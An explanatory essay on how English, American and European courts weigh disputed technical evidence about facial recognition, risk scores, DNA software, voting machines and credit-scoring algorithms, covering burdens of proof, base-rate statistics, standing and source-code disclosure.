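# How courts weigh contested technical evidence when new AI systems are challenged

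## What a court decides, and the ideas needed to follow it

People who object to a new technical system used by a police force, government agency or company can challenge it in court, and a judge may have to rule while engineers and statisticians still disagree about how well it works. Judges have faced this problem with surveillance, DNA evidence, software that scores people for benefits or bail, and more recently facial recognition and other AI systems. Few judges have technical training. They depend on what the parties present, and they must rule even when a scientist would wait for more data.

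They can do so because of the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if a fact stays unproved. If nobody can show whether a system misidentifies women more often than men, the side with the burden loses on that point. Another rule, the standard of proof, sets how sure the court must be. These rules matter a great deal with new technology, because the deployer (the company, agency or police force that puts the system into use) usually holds the test results, while the burden usually falls on somebody who has never seen them.

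### Four kinds of case

In a **judicial review**, a judge asks whether a public body acted lawfully. The English court rules define the claim by the public function at issue, so what an organisation is doing matters more than what sort of organisation it is, as the law firm Ashurst notes in *Judicial Review*. The claimant must show that the body had no legal power to make the decision, breached human rights, acted irrationally or followed an unfair procedure, the grounds set out in Blake Morgan's *Judicial review in the headlines*. In a human rights claim, once the claimant shows that a system interferes with a right such as privacy, the public body must justify the interference. Judges normally work from written statements without hearing witnesses, and where the statements conflict they tend to accept the public body's account unless the documents contradict it. This puts claimants at a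 disadvantage when their case depends on a disputed engineering question. American federal courts review agencies in a broadly similar way, setting aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious".

A **claim for damages** is a claim for money by someone who says the system injured them. The claimant must ordinarily prove a legal wrong (such as carelessness or a defective product), a loss, and a causal link between the two, showing that each is more likely than not. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence. A claimant who shows a 51% chance that the system caused the loss can therefore recover all of it, while one who shows a 45% chance generally recovers nothing.

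In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt; English judges tell jurors that they must be sure. That standard applies to the elements of the offence, so a single DNA result or face match need not meet it alone. When the defence challenges such evidence, the first argument is often about whether the jury should hear it. In American federal courts the prosecution then has to persuade the judge only that its expert evidence more likely than not satisfies Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony that the Supreme Court interpreted in *Daubert* (1993). A technique can therefore be admitted under this lower standard and then help support a verdict that requires near certainty.

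The last kind is a request for an **interim order**, a temporary order made before the full case is heard, which American courts call a preliminary injunction. The claimant carries the burden but need not prove the whole case. English judges generally ask whether there is a serious question to try, whether money could later repair the harm on either side, and where the balance of convenience lies. American federal judges require the claimant to show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an order. This is a stricter test, so the same early, incomplete evidence about a system could be enough for an order in England but not in an American federal court.

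One incident can lead to all four. If police stop a man after a false face match, he could sue the force for damages, seek judicial review of its policy and ask the court to suspend the cameras until it rules. If he were prosecuted as a result, he could also contest the match at trial. The judge would need different information about the same cameras in each case.

### Lawful, or right?

Newcomers often misread the result of a judicial review. *Judicial review*, a page of public guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales, describes such a case as "a challenge to the way in which a decision has been made". The court does not replace the decision with the one it would have preferred. A judge can therefore uphold a mediocre system if the public body adopted it properly, or rule against an excellent one if the body skipped required legal steps. When Edward Bridges won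 his 2020 appeal over South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, the judges did not hold that the software was too inaccurate to use.

The usual remedy for a successful challenge is a quashing order, which undoes the decision. The law firm Ward Hadaway warns clients in *Judicial review* that the public body may reach the same outcome when it decides again.

Deployers have an interest in blurring the line between whether a system is lawful and whether it works. After London's Metropolitan Police won a case of this kind, its statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reported the ruling that its use was lawful alongside the force's own claim that the technology "works".

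Accuracy can still matter in judicial review. A judge deciding whether an intrusion on privacy is proportionate needs some idea of how often the system errs, and a public body that never looked into known errors may have acted irrationally or broken a duty to inquire. The court usually considers accuracy by asking what the deployer knew and checked. In a damages claim, however, the court must decide whether the software was defective if the parties dispute it.

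### Admissible, or convincing?

A court decides whether to admit a piece of evidence (admissibility) and, if it does, how much that evidence counts (weight). In a jury trial, the judge decides admissibility and the jurors decide weight, so a judge who thinks a study is weak but usable should let the jury hear it and leave its weaknesses to cross-examination.

American judges have a handbook for these decisions, the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025). Since December 2025 it has included a chapter on AI, Baker and Hobart's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the manual's *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, Kaye and Stern (2025), a lawyer and a statistician, write that courts generally admit well-designed statistical studies and that the dispute is often over how much weight to give them. They also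 note that a court's decision can depend heavily on who will weigh the evidence. One federal court admitted a survey with a 98% non-response rate because a judge would weigh it without a jury. Another excluded a survey with a 95% non-response rate and many other defects.

Excluding evidence can end a case, because a claimant whose only expert is barred from testifying often has no other way to prove causation. The law firm Dechert expects judges to consult the new manual for rulings that could decide the whole dispute, and therefore advises lawyers to study it.

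### One error rate, two descriptions

In an invented example, police point a camera at a busy street, and software compares 100,000 passing faces with a watchlist. Twenty of those passers-by are on the list. The software flags 90% of the people on the list and 0.02% of the people who are not. The second figure is its false-positive rate, the share of people not on the list whom it wrongly flags.

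| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| No alert | 2 | 99,960 | 99,962 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

The police can truthfully say that the software wrongly flags 1 face in 5,000, and a campaigner can truthfully say that 53% of its alerts (20 out of 38) are wrong. Both figures are based on the same 20 people, but the police divide by everyone who walked past, while the campaigner divides by everyone the software flagged.

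The two figures lie so far apart because of the base rate, the share of the crowd that really is on the list. Here it is tiny, 1 in 5,000, so a very small error rate applied to an enormous number of innocent people yields as many alerts as a good detection rate applied to a handful of wanted ones. Put 200 wanted people in the crowd and leave the software alone, and only 10% of alerts are false. With two wanted people the figure is 92%. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *d* the detection rate, then

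share of alerts that are false = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

Forensic scientists often reach the same result using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For a yes-or-no test, it is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.9 / 0.0002, or 4,500. Kaye and Stern explain that the odds after seeing the evidence equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before. Before any alert, the odds that a given passer-by was on the list were about 1 to 5,000. Multiplying by 4,500 gives odds of 0.9 to 1, or a probability of 47%, which matches the 18 correct alerts out of 38.

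Someone who hears "4,500" and concludes that the man is almost certainly on the list commits the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Defence lawyers and doctors can make the same mistake. The Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Probabilities for propositions* illustrates it with a disease that 1% of people have and a test that is right for 95% of the sick and 95% of the healthy. Among 10,000 people, the test correctly identifies 95 who are sick and wrongly flags 495 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has a 16% chance of having the disease.

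Real false-alert rates, like the invented ones, depend on whether false alerts are counted as a share of faces scanned or of alerts raised. Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a rate of 0.0003%, or ten people among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. That is about one-sixtieth of the invented camera's rate. The South East Londoner, a local news site, reported the 2025 rate as 0.56%, down from 87.5% in 2020, evidently counting false alerts as a share of all alerts. The force's own log, Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), has the clearest single case. On 26 June 2026 in Harlesden, the cameras scanned an estimated 5,414 faces and raised six alerts, one of them false. The force recorded a false-alert rate of 0.018%, but as a share of alerts it is 17%. The log also contains an arithmetic error.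 For one false alert among 12,308 faces in Uxbridge on 1 October, it gives 0.00008% instead of 0.008%, apparently because someone forgot to multiply by 100.

Two London trials of facial recognition come close to a natural experiment. The British Transport Police began testing it at railway stations in February 2026. By June they had scanned over 330,000 faces, with no correct alerts and one false one, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a newspaper report. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) put the later total at more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match, and no arrests directly from the technology. In a Croydon shopping area, the Metropolitan Police scanned 470,000 faces and also recorded one false alert, according to Biometric Update's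 *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. But the Croydon trial led to more than 170 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The two trials had almost the same rate of false alerts per face scanned, but the railway system's only alert up to June was false, compared with less than 1% of Croydon's alerts.

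The most likely reason is that few people on the railway watchlist walked past, though it is possible that more did and the software missed them. The number of alerts cannot show which happened, because nobody records the people on the watchlist whom the software misses. To measure detection, testers have to send volunteers whose identities they know through the crowd.

The right way of counting depends on the legal question. A judge weighing the burden on the public needs to know how many innocent passers-by the police will stop, and the right figure for that is the false-alert rate per face multiplied by the number of faces. When the question is whether an officer had good reason to detain a particular man because of an alert, the share of alerts that prove false matters far more.

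Some rates rest on too few cases to be reliable. Kaye and Stern describe a home pregnancy test that its maker advertised as 99.5% accurate, based on one mistake in 200 results. Only two of the 200 women were not pregnant, so the results gave the maker almost no information about false positives. A similar problem arises in London, where eight of the police force's ten false facial recognition alerts involved Black people. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported the force's reply that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the scanned faces belonged to Black people. If the share was three in ten, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts out of ten about once in 600 tries. If it was half, chance would do so about once in 18 tries.

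### The steps of a case

The steps below are in roughly the order in which the reasoning builds. Few cases go through all of them, and a claimant who wants an interim order will ask for it near the start.

1. The claimant picks the legal question and shows standing, the right to bring the case, which usually requires a real or threatened injury.
2. The parties argue over access to the code, the data and the test results.
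3. The judge decides whether to admit an expert's opinion or a machine's output.
4. Where experts disagree, the judge or jury chooses between them.
5. If the deployer is a public body, the court decides how much deference to give it, that is, how far to accept its technical judgment because of its expertise or authority.
6. The court works out what to do about a trial-stage deployment, where the deployer uses the system on real people while still calling it a pilot, test or experiment, or about software that has changed since anyone tested it.
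7. The court grants or refuses an interim order.
8. In a claim for damages, the claimant tries to prove that the system caused the harm.
9. The court gives its ruling and any remedy, and the deployer drops the system, alters it or carries on.

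## Choosing the legal question and showing a right to sue

Whoever brings a case picks the legal question, which determines which technical facts the judge needs. Judges can decide some questions with hardly any. In April 2026 two High Court judges in London rejected a challenge to live facial recognition without using the modelling the claimants had commissioned or anyone testing the police's accuracy figures.

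The dispute began on 23 February 2024, when cameras near London Bridge station wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, to his brother, who was on a Metropolitan Police watchlist. Officers doubted that they had the right person but still questioned Thompson, made him prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued that May.

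### One question about one document

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a public body that interferes with it must pass two tests. The interference must be "in accordance with the law", meaning that published rules must be clear enough to stop officials acting on whim. It must also be proportionate, so that the benefit justifies the intrusion. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the claimants argued only that the police had failed the first test. Their barrister, Dan Squires, said that the force's written policy left officers too much freedom to choose where to put the cameras. A second ground, on free expression and assembly, raised the same issue.

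The claimants accepted that the police had the power to use the technology and to write a policy for it. They did not argue that using it was disproportionate, or raise any issue under the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups.

The claimants probably chose this point because Squires had won the Bridges appeal on it in 2020, when South Wales Police had no written criteria for where its cameras could go. In that case the Court of Appeal rejected the proportionality argument, holding that the effect on each passer-by was negligible and grew no weightier because other people were affected too. The claimants left out the equality duty, although that argument had also succeeded in Bridges. But the Metropolitan Police had also read the 2020 judgment. Panopticon's *AI and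 Policing*, a post on the blog of the barristers' chambers that represented the force, calls this "a big advantage".

The force's policy, in effect since 11 September 2024, allows cameras in three situations: at "hotspots" for crime or missing people, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, and where specific intelligence places a wanted person at a location. Squires focused on crime hotspots. The police divide London into hexagons 400 metres across, and a hexagon can count as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for that police area. Officers may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres.

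### 85%, 62% or 7.6% of London

To show how little this ruled out, the claimants hired Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London who mostly works on health care. Using public crime data and a grid of squares, he estimated that 47% of the Metropolitan Police's area could count as crime hotspots and a further 38% was close enough to count as access routes, for a total of 85%.

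Lindsey Chiswick, the force's lead on facial recognition, replied that Utley had included back gardens, private buildings and the River Thames, and had treated everything within 300 metres of a hotspot as an access route. In her team's model, hotspots covered 25% of London, and the parts of them where a camera could stand covered 7.6%. Utley then commissioned a mapping company to measure only roads, tracks, paths and roadsides. His new total was 62%, with 52% in hotspots and 10% on access routes.

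The last two figures are closer than they look, because they almost certainly have different denominators. Roads do not cover 62% of London, so Utley's number must be a share of the road network. The police number is a share of London's whole surface, including the river and gardens, and it leaves out access routes. By the police's method, a city with a camera on every pavement would still score far below 100%. Utley's measure is more useful to someone who wants to know whether they could walk across London without passing a possible camera site. There is still a real disagreement over whether hotspots make up 25% of the city or around half, probably because of the word "or" in the policy. If an area can qualify by being in the top quarter for either the level of crime or its growth, hotspots can include up to half of all areas, whereas the police seem to have used a single ranking.

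The judges resolved none of this. They called the figures of 85% and 62% "unenlightening" and gave four reasons.

1. Utley had modelled one rule, on where crime-hotspot cameras could go. The policy also restricts who can be on the watchlist and why the police may deploy, and it requires a senior officer to find each deployment proportionate. His model could not take account of those limits.
2. The size of the area has no inherent link to lawfulness. A policy that covers most of London may be lawful, and one that covers a small part may be arbitrary. The size also followed from the decision to use the top quarter instead of, say, the top tenth, which the claimants had not challenged.
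3. The claimants' legal argument was that officers could pick almost any crowded place, but their solicitors had never asked Utley to study crowds. Chiswick had. Cameras at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush saw about 97 faces a minute, and those at Thornton Heath about 9, and both places were hotspots. Tower Bridge and the Tate Modern were crowded and were not.
4. Squires accepted that the police might be justified in using the cameras in crowded places such as football stadiums, and he did not explain why crowds were a legal problem elsewhere.

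The third reason is a criticism of the instructions, and better instructions would have fixed the problem. The figures would have failed for the second reason however good the modelling was. I think that reason is strong but not airtight. Lord Sumption, in the Supreme Court ruling that supplied the judges' test, wrote that a measure's breadth is relevant to its quality as law where it makes the effects hard to foresee. A map on which almost nowhere is off limits is some evidence that the location rule has no effect. The judges' answer was that the other rules provided the restraint. To meet that, the claimants would have needed different data, such as how often senior officers had refused an application.

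English courts admit expert evidence only if they reasonably need it to resolve the case, so the judges refused permission to rely on Utley's reports. They also excluded Chiswick's last statement in reply, and compared the exchange between the two witnesses to ping pong.

### A campaigner who was not an expert

Carlo had watched the cameras in use since 2017, and the judges did not doubt her knowledge. But her lawyers did not present her as an expert, she had not taken on an expert's duty to give the court objective opinions, and she was campaigning against the policy. An ordinary witness may give evidence of facts but not opinions, so most of her first statement was inadmissible. Her third statement contained so much argument that the judges declined to pick out the few usable sentences.

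Her fifth statement, by contrast, failed mainly because it concerned how officers behaved, while the claim challenged only the wording of the policy. Some of the statement was factual observation. She described poor signs near the cameras and police stopping people who had covered their faces, and said an officer at London Bridge had told her that covering one's face was suspicious. These facts could have been central to a claim about a particular deployment.

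### The accuracy figures nobody contested

The judges set out how often the system made mistakes, using a note they had asked one of the police's barristers to prepare and a 2023 evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory ran the software on footage from real deployments.

| Setting | Length of watchlist | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | 1,000 | 1 in 60,000 faces (0.002%) |
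| Laboratory test | 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 faces (0.017%) |
| Live use, 1 January to 10 September 2024 | not given | 1 in 33,435 faces; 2.1% of alerts |
| Live use, 11 September to 31 December 2024 | about 15,500 on average | none in 453 alerts |
| Live use, 1 January to 10 October 2025 | about 15,500 on average, up to May | 12 in total; police approached nobody in four of them |

Together, the two figures for early 2024 imply about one alert for every 700 faces. The run of 453 alerts without an error is unlikely to be luck, since the earlier rate would have produced nine or ten errors. The force had raised the similarity score needed for an alert from 0.6 to 0.64 that July, which would explain some or all of the improvement but presumably also caused it to miss more wanted people.

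An expert for the claimants could have asked why the live error rate in early 2024 was less than a fifth of the rate in the test, even though longer watchlists produce more false matches and the live lists were 50% longer than the longest one tested. Nobody had reason to find out. The judges did not see the laboratory's report itself. They relied on Chiswick's description of it, including her statement that error rates did not differ significantly by race or sex, because the claimants offered no evidence against it. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, researchers on policing and probability, point out that a difference can be unfair in practice without being statistically significant, and that the laboratory did find racial bias at lower settings. They also note that the police delete each watchlist after use, so outsiders cannot check whom the cameras missed.

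Technical evidence about intrusiveness or discrimination would have mattered even on the narrow question. The judges accepted that a more intrusive power needs more precise rules. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog that intervened in the case, urged them to reassess how intrusive facial recognition had become, but they declined because nothing in the evidence persuaded them that the technology had changed much since 2020. They also accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the test, but Squires had "no more than faintly asserted" that risk, and the claimants had focused their expert evidence on a map.

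### A new policy in the middle of the case

Officers stopped Thompson under an older policy than the one the judges upheld. Eleven days after he sued, the police asked his solicitors to pause the case while the force reviewed its rules, and conceded that parts of the old policy were unclear and could look too permissive. The claimants refused, but a judge granted the pause. The new policy came out in September 2024, and the claimants rewrote their case to attack it, which made Utley's first report, on the old rules, useless. In December the parties settled the original claim, and the police agreed to pay Thompson an undisclosed sum, so no court ruled on whether they had treated him lawfully.

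Big Brother Watch is partly right to credit the lawsuit with the changes and to say that the police dropped broad watchlist categories, such as victims and associates of people on a list. The new policy still lets officers list a victim of serious crime in some circumstances. The force had also decided in March 2024 to review its rules, after it stopped Thompson but before he sued, though the suit may have made the review faster or more thorough.

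Thompson said on the day of the judgment that he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. By early December 2026 there was no public report that the Court of Appeal had given permission or heard the case. The police had meanwhile announced plans to use the cameras in the West End and Soho, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026).

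### Who has a right to sue

Thompson and Carlo easily showed standing. A claimant under the Human Rights Act must be a victim of the alleged breach, and the police accepted that both were. Carlo complained that she had stayed away from protests and the Notting Hill Carnival to avoid the cameras.

An American federal court might well have dismissed her case. A claimant there must show a real, personal injury that has happened or is likely to happen soon, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would help. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and human rights groups could not sue over secret surveillance merely because they had taken costly precautions against it. The proof required grows as the case proceeds, from plausible allegations at the start to evidence at trial.

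*Curling v. Raffensperger*, a case about voting machines in Georgia, shows how many technical questions this rule can leave undecided. A group of voters and the Coalition for Good Governance, a campaign organisation, sued in 2017 over touchscreen machines whose software dated from 2002. In August 2019 the federal court barred the state from using them. By then Georgia had already chosen a replacement, and the claimants changed their case to challenge that instead. In the new system, a voter makes choices on a screen and a printer produces a paper ballot with those choices in readable text and in a QR code, but the scanner counts only the code.

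The claimants' main expert was Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. In 2021 he reported that an attacker could put malicious software on a voting machine or its printer and change the codes but not the text, so that even a careful voter would notice nothing. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed his findings in June 2022 and listed nine vulnerabilities. At a 17-day trial in January 2024, he showed that pushing a ballpoint pen into the back of a machine could restart it in a mode that gave access to its election files. Other evidence indicated that outsiders had obtained the state's election software in a breach in Coffee County after the 2020 election.

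Judge Amy Totenberg had taken this evidence seriously. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Order* (2023), she listed "serious security issues" arising from the breach and sent four of the claims to trial, although the state's main defence was already that the claimants lacked standing to sue. In the same court's *Opinion and Order* (2025), she dismissed the case on that ground. Between the trial and the dismissal, the Supreme Court had defined the requirements for standing more sharply in a case about abortion pills.

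The claimants argued that they were injured because they could not check that the code matched their choices and because they had to review their ballots twice, once on the screen and once on paper. Totenberg found no precedent that gave voters an enforceable right to read the code, and she regarded the double check as an inconvenience that did not stop anyone from voting. The claimants did not allege that the machines had miscounted or would miscount their votes.

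That omission was probably deliberate, and it points to a dilemma for anyone who sues over a security flaw. The law clearly protects the right to have one's vote counted, but Halderman's evidence showed that an attack was possible, and a court would want evidence that one was likely. It was certain that voters at the machines could not read the code, but the law did not protect against that. The people who sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, fearing it would destroy the Earth, also had trouble showing that the harm was likely.

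Totenberg wrote that without standing she could make no findings of fact, so after seven years there is no ruling on whether Georgia's system was secure. The Georgia Secretary of State (2025) nevertheless announced a "resounding vindication" of the state's elections. Clark Hill (2025), the law firm that had argued the standing point for the state for more than six years, reported that the court also refused the claimants' request for nearly $6 million in legal fees.

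In January 2026, the federal appeals court for the same region rejected another suit by the Coalition, over an election law, for lack of standing (Bloomberg Law, *Georgia Election Law Challenge Rejected on Appeal Over Standing*, 2026). In May, it held that two voters could not sue merely because they had lost confidence in the state's elections (Riggall, *11th Circ. Says Voter Suit Can't Rest On 'Shaken Confidence'*, 2026).

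Defenders of the rule say that courts should deal with injuries and leave general complaints to elected politicians. *Curling* gives them some support, because after the trial Georgia's legislature passed a law making the readable text the official vote from July 2026, and Totenberg credited the claimants' work with prompting legislative action. But the rule works much less well for hidden errors, because it is harder to find anyone with a right to sue over them. A man whom police stop after a false match knows that something went wrong, but a voter does not know when an attacker has altered the code on her ballot.

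### What each legal question makes relevant

| Claim | What the court asks | Technical facts that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy: clear rules | Do published rules stop officials using the system on whim? | What data the system takes, and how intrusive that is |
| Privacy: proportionality | Does the benefit justify the intrusion? | Numbers scanned, false alerts, wanted people found, gentler alternatives |
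| Discrimination | Does the system treat some groups worse, or did the public body fail to check? | Error rates by group at the settings in use, places of use, the deployer's own tests |
| Procedure | Did the deployer take the steps the law requires? | Whether its assessments cover the system it actually runs |
| Product safety | Was the product defective, and did the defect injure the claimant? | Failure rates, safer designs, records of the incident |

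Figures that the judges only recorded would have mattered to a proportionality claim in London. The Commission's statistician found that 130 deployments up to May 2025 scanned about 1.7 million people, and that on average the police identified 0.06% of the names on the watchlist. That is about nine people found for every 13,000 scanned. Holgate and Farbey expressly did not consider whether this was a good return.

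A claim under the equality duty is easier to prove than a direct claim of discrimination, because the claimant need only show that the public body did not take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The laboratory's evaluation would have made that harder to show against the London force. Procedural claims are often the easiest to prove, but the deployer can repeat the step properly and keep using the system. Product safety claims allow the court to examine nearly all the engineering, and an injured person has little difficulty showing standing. However, these claims come after the injury, and the claimant must prove what caused it.

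A narrow claim can still be the right one. It is cheaper, it avoids a contest between experts that the deployer is better equipped to win, and in 2020 it worked. William Page, a law lecturer at Birmingham, argues on the legal blog Inforrm that the London claimants went too far in this direction and left the legality of facial recognition only partly examined. Several warning signs were visible before the hearing:

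- The claimants had no quarrel with the deployer's error rates, even though an error had started the case.
- Their expert's number could have been twice as large or half as large without changing the legal answer.
- They had conceded the decision that produced the number, here the use of the top quarter.
- Their best facts were about practice and their claim was about a document. Squires pointed to records suggesting that the police had used the same list of more than 10,000 names in different places. The judges agreed that coincidence was an unlikely explanation, but he had not pleaded the point and they could not rule on it.
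- They could not name a safeguard that was missing. At the first Bridges hearing, in 2019, Squires had proposed several, and the judges found it "telling" that this time he proposed none.
- The deployer could end the dispute by redrafting, as the police had already done once.

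## Getting hold of code, data and test results

A claimant challenging how well a system works needs evidence of its performance but usually starts with none. A defendant sees his own risk score, but the company that sold the software keeps the formula and the state keeps the records of who reoffended. The organization using the system may lack this information too. Houston's school district used computer-generated scores to decide which teachers to dismiss, but the company that produced the scores would not show the district how it calculated them. After New Jersey detectives sent footage of a robber to the New York police for a face search, a judge ruled that New Jersey's prosecutors did not have to hand over details of software they did not control.

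How much a challenger can demand depends on the kind of case. New Jersey prosecutors must open most of their file to the defence. In an American civil suit, the parties can demand each other's documents once the claim survives early attempts to dismiss it. In judicial review, English judges seldom order disclosure and rely mainly on the public body's duty to be candid. Some people instead request the information under a freedom of information law or the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.

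Those who hold the information often reply that it is a trade secret that competitors would copy. Governments also argue that disclosure would help people cheat or attack the system. Some judges have accepted these claims. Others have ordered disclosure on conditions, asked for the material to be shown only to a court or regulator, or ruled against the deployer because it would not explain itself.

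### A risk score with four warnings

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge had a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a program that Northpointe sells to predict reoffending. COMPAS rates people from one to ten on three kinds of risk, and Loomis scored high on all three. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

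Northpointe does not reveal how the program weighs its factors. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check whether the judge had relied on accurate information, as the constitution requires. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal. Earlier cases had condemned judges for using reports that the defendant never saw, but Loomis had the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, such as how often the police had arrested him (12 times), and he could have corrected any wrong answers.

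This protects a defendant against typing errors, but it does not help him find out whether the program gives 12 arrests a sensible weight or whom it compares him with. David Thompson, his expert witness, had testified that the judge could not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The court's answer was to require four warnings in any such report to a sentencing judge:

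- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program calculates its scores.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised the question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its users must keep monitoring and readjusting it as populations change.

The court also held that judges may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live in the community. Loomis's sentence stood because the judge had other reasons for it and said he would have imposed it without the score.

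Only the first warning is about secrecy. Wisconsin could have dealt with the second itself by comparing scores with its own records of who reoffended, since it had chosen COMPAS for the whole state in 2012. New York had done such a study and found the program's accuracy satisfactory. ProPublica, a news organisation, compared scores with later arrests for more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It reported that the program wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk far more often than white ones, which Northpointe disputed. Neither study needed the formula. The Wisconsin judges described this research but said they were in no position to judge its reliability, so a sentencing judge who reads the warnings learns to be careful but not whether a score of eight should be a five.

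The rules on expert testimony do not apply at sentencing, so the state never had to prove that COMPAS was reliable. A defendant who challenges a sentence in Wisconsin must show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on something improper, which was hard for Loomis to do because he could not see the formula.

### 170,000 lines under a protective order

Corey Pickett's lawyers asked for the program that had linked him to a revolver through DNA. On an April night in 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Pickett and another man nearby and found the revolver along the route Pickett had run. The DNA on it was unsuitable for the usual method of analysis, so prosecutors sent the laboratory data to Cybergenetics, a firm in Pittsburgh. Its program, TrueAllele, uses mathematical models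 and simulations to calculate a likelihood ratio for small or mixed samples.

Cybergenetics co-founder Mark Perlin testified for the prosecution that the program had about 170,000 lines of code, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour, and that at least ten other groups had developed similar software. Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert look at the code on its own computer, under video surveillance, at a time and place the company chose. The expert could take notes only by hand and would face an automatic fine of $1 million for a breach. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had reviewed two rival programs for other defendants, objected that he could not inspect the code rigorously without running it, which the offer did not allow.

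The trial judge refused the defence's request. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), reversed that decision. It held that when the prosecution relies on an expert who uses novel DNA software of this kind, the defence may have the source code and the development records under a protective order, a court order that limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The defendant must first show a "particularized need", and the judge considers four things:

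1. whether there is a rational basis for the request, including how far expert evidence supports it;
2. how specific it is;
3. how the court can protect the company's property;
4. anything else particular to the case.

Perlin's main argument was that validation studies, which run a program on samples and check the results, had already shown that TrueAllele worked. Of the 36 studies, only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. Eighteen courts elsewhere had refused to let defendants examine the code. The New Jersey judges thought those rulings relied too heavily on Perlin's testimony and on one another. They added that if the code was as sound as he said, everyone would benefit from confirming this before trial.

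Trade secrets law exists to stop competitors stealing from each other, and a defence expert who is barred from working for a competitor poses little threat to the company. The protective order therefore answers the commercial objection well, but it is less useful to other defendants. Under the terms that Pickett's own lawyers proposed, the expert could not disclose any of the material outside the case, so someone in another state who faced the same program would have to start again.

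In September 2025 Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, ordered the government to give the source code of a program called BOSCO to Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government (*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). BOSCO decides whether households are poor or vulnerable enough for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio had first asked for the code in 2018 (Civio, 2025). The government objected on grounds of intellectual property and security. The judges weighed both against the public's interest in knowing how the state makes decisions, and held that neither gave the government an absolute right to refuse.

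Civio sued under Spain's transparency law, so it did not need a wronged client, an expert or a criminal trial. But the judges only had to decide whether Civio could have the code, as the Zaragoza legal scholar Tahirí Moreno (2025) notes in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*. They did not decide whether BOSCO had treated anyone wrongly. The code should help to answer that, because BOSCO checks applicants against eligibility criteria fixed in law, and a programmer can compare the code with those criteria.

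### Letting a court or regulator look

Judges can also see the secret themselves and decide how much to pass on. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in a case where an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, Vienna's city council was trying to enforce an earlier court order requiring Dun & Bradstreet to explain the check. The company had given only a limited explanation and claimed trade secrecy for the rest.

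In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what such an explanation must contain. The company must explain how it used this customer's data to reach this result. According to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, this can include how different data would have changed the outcome. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. If the company says that part of the explanation is secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The court also ruled that Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

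The customer therefore gets something she can use without the company's competitors getting anything. But the judge has to assess technical material without hearing from the other side's expert. If judges on a state supreme court cannot assess published studies of COMPAS, a local judge assessing an unpublished credit model will probably need an independent expert, and somebody has to pay for one.

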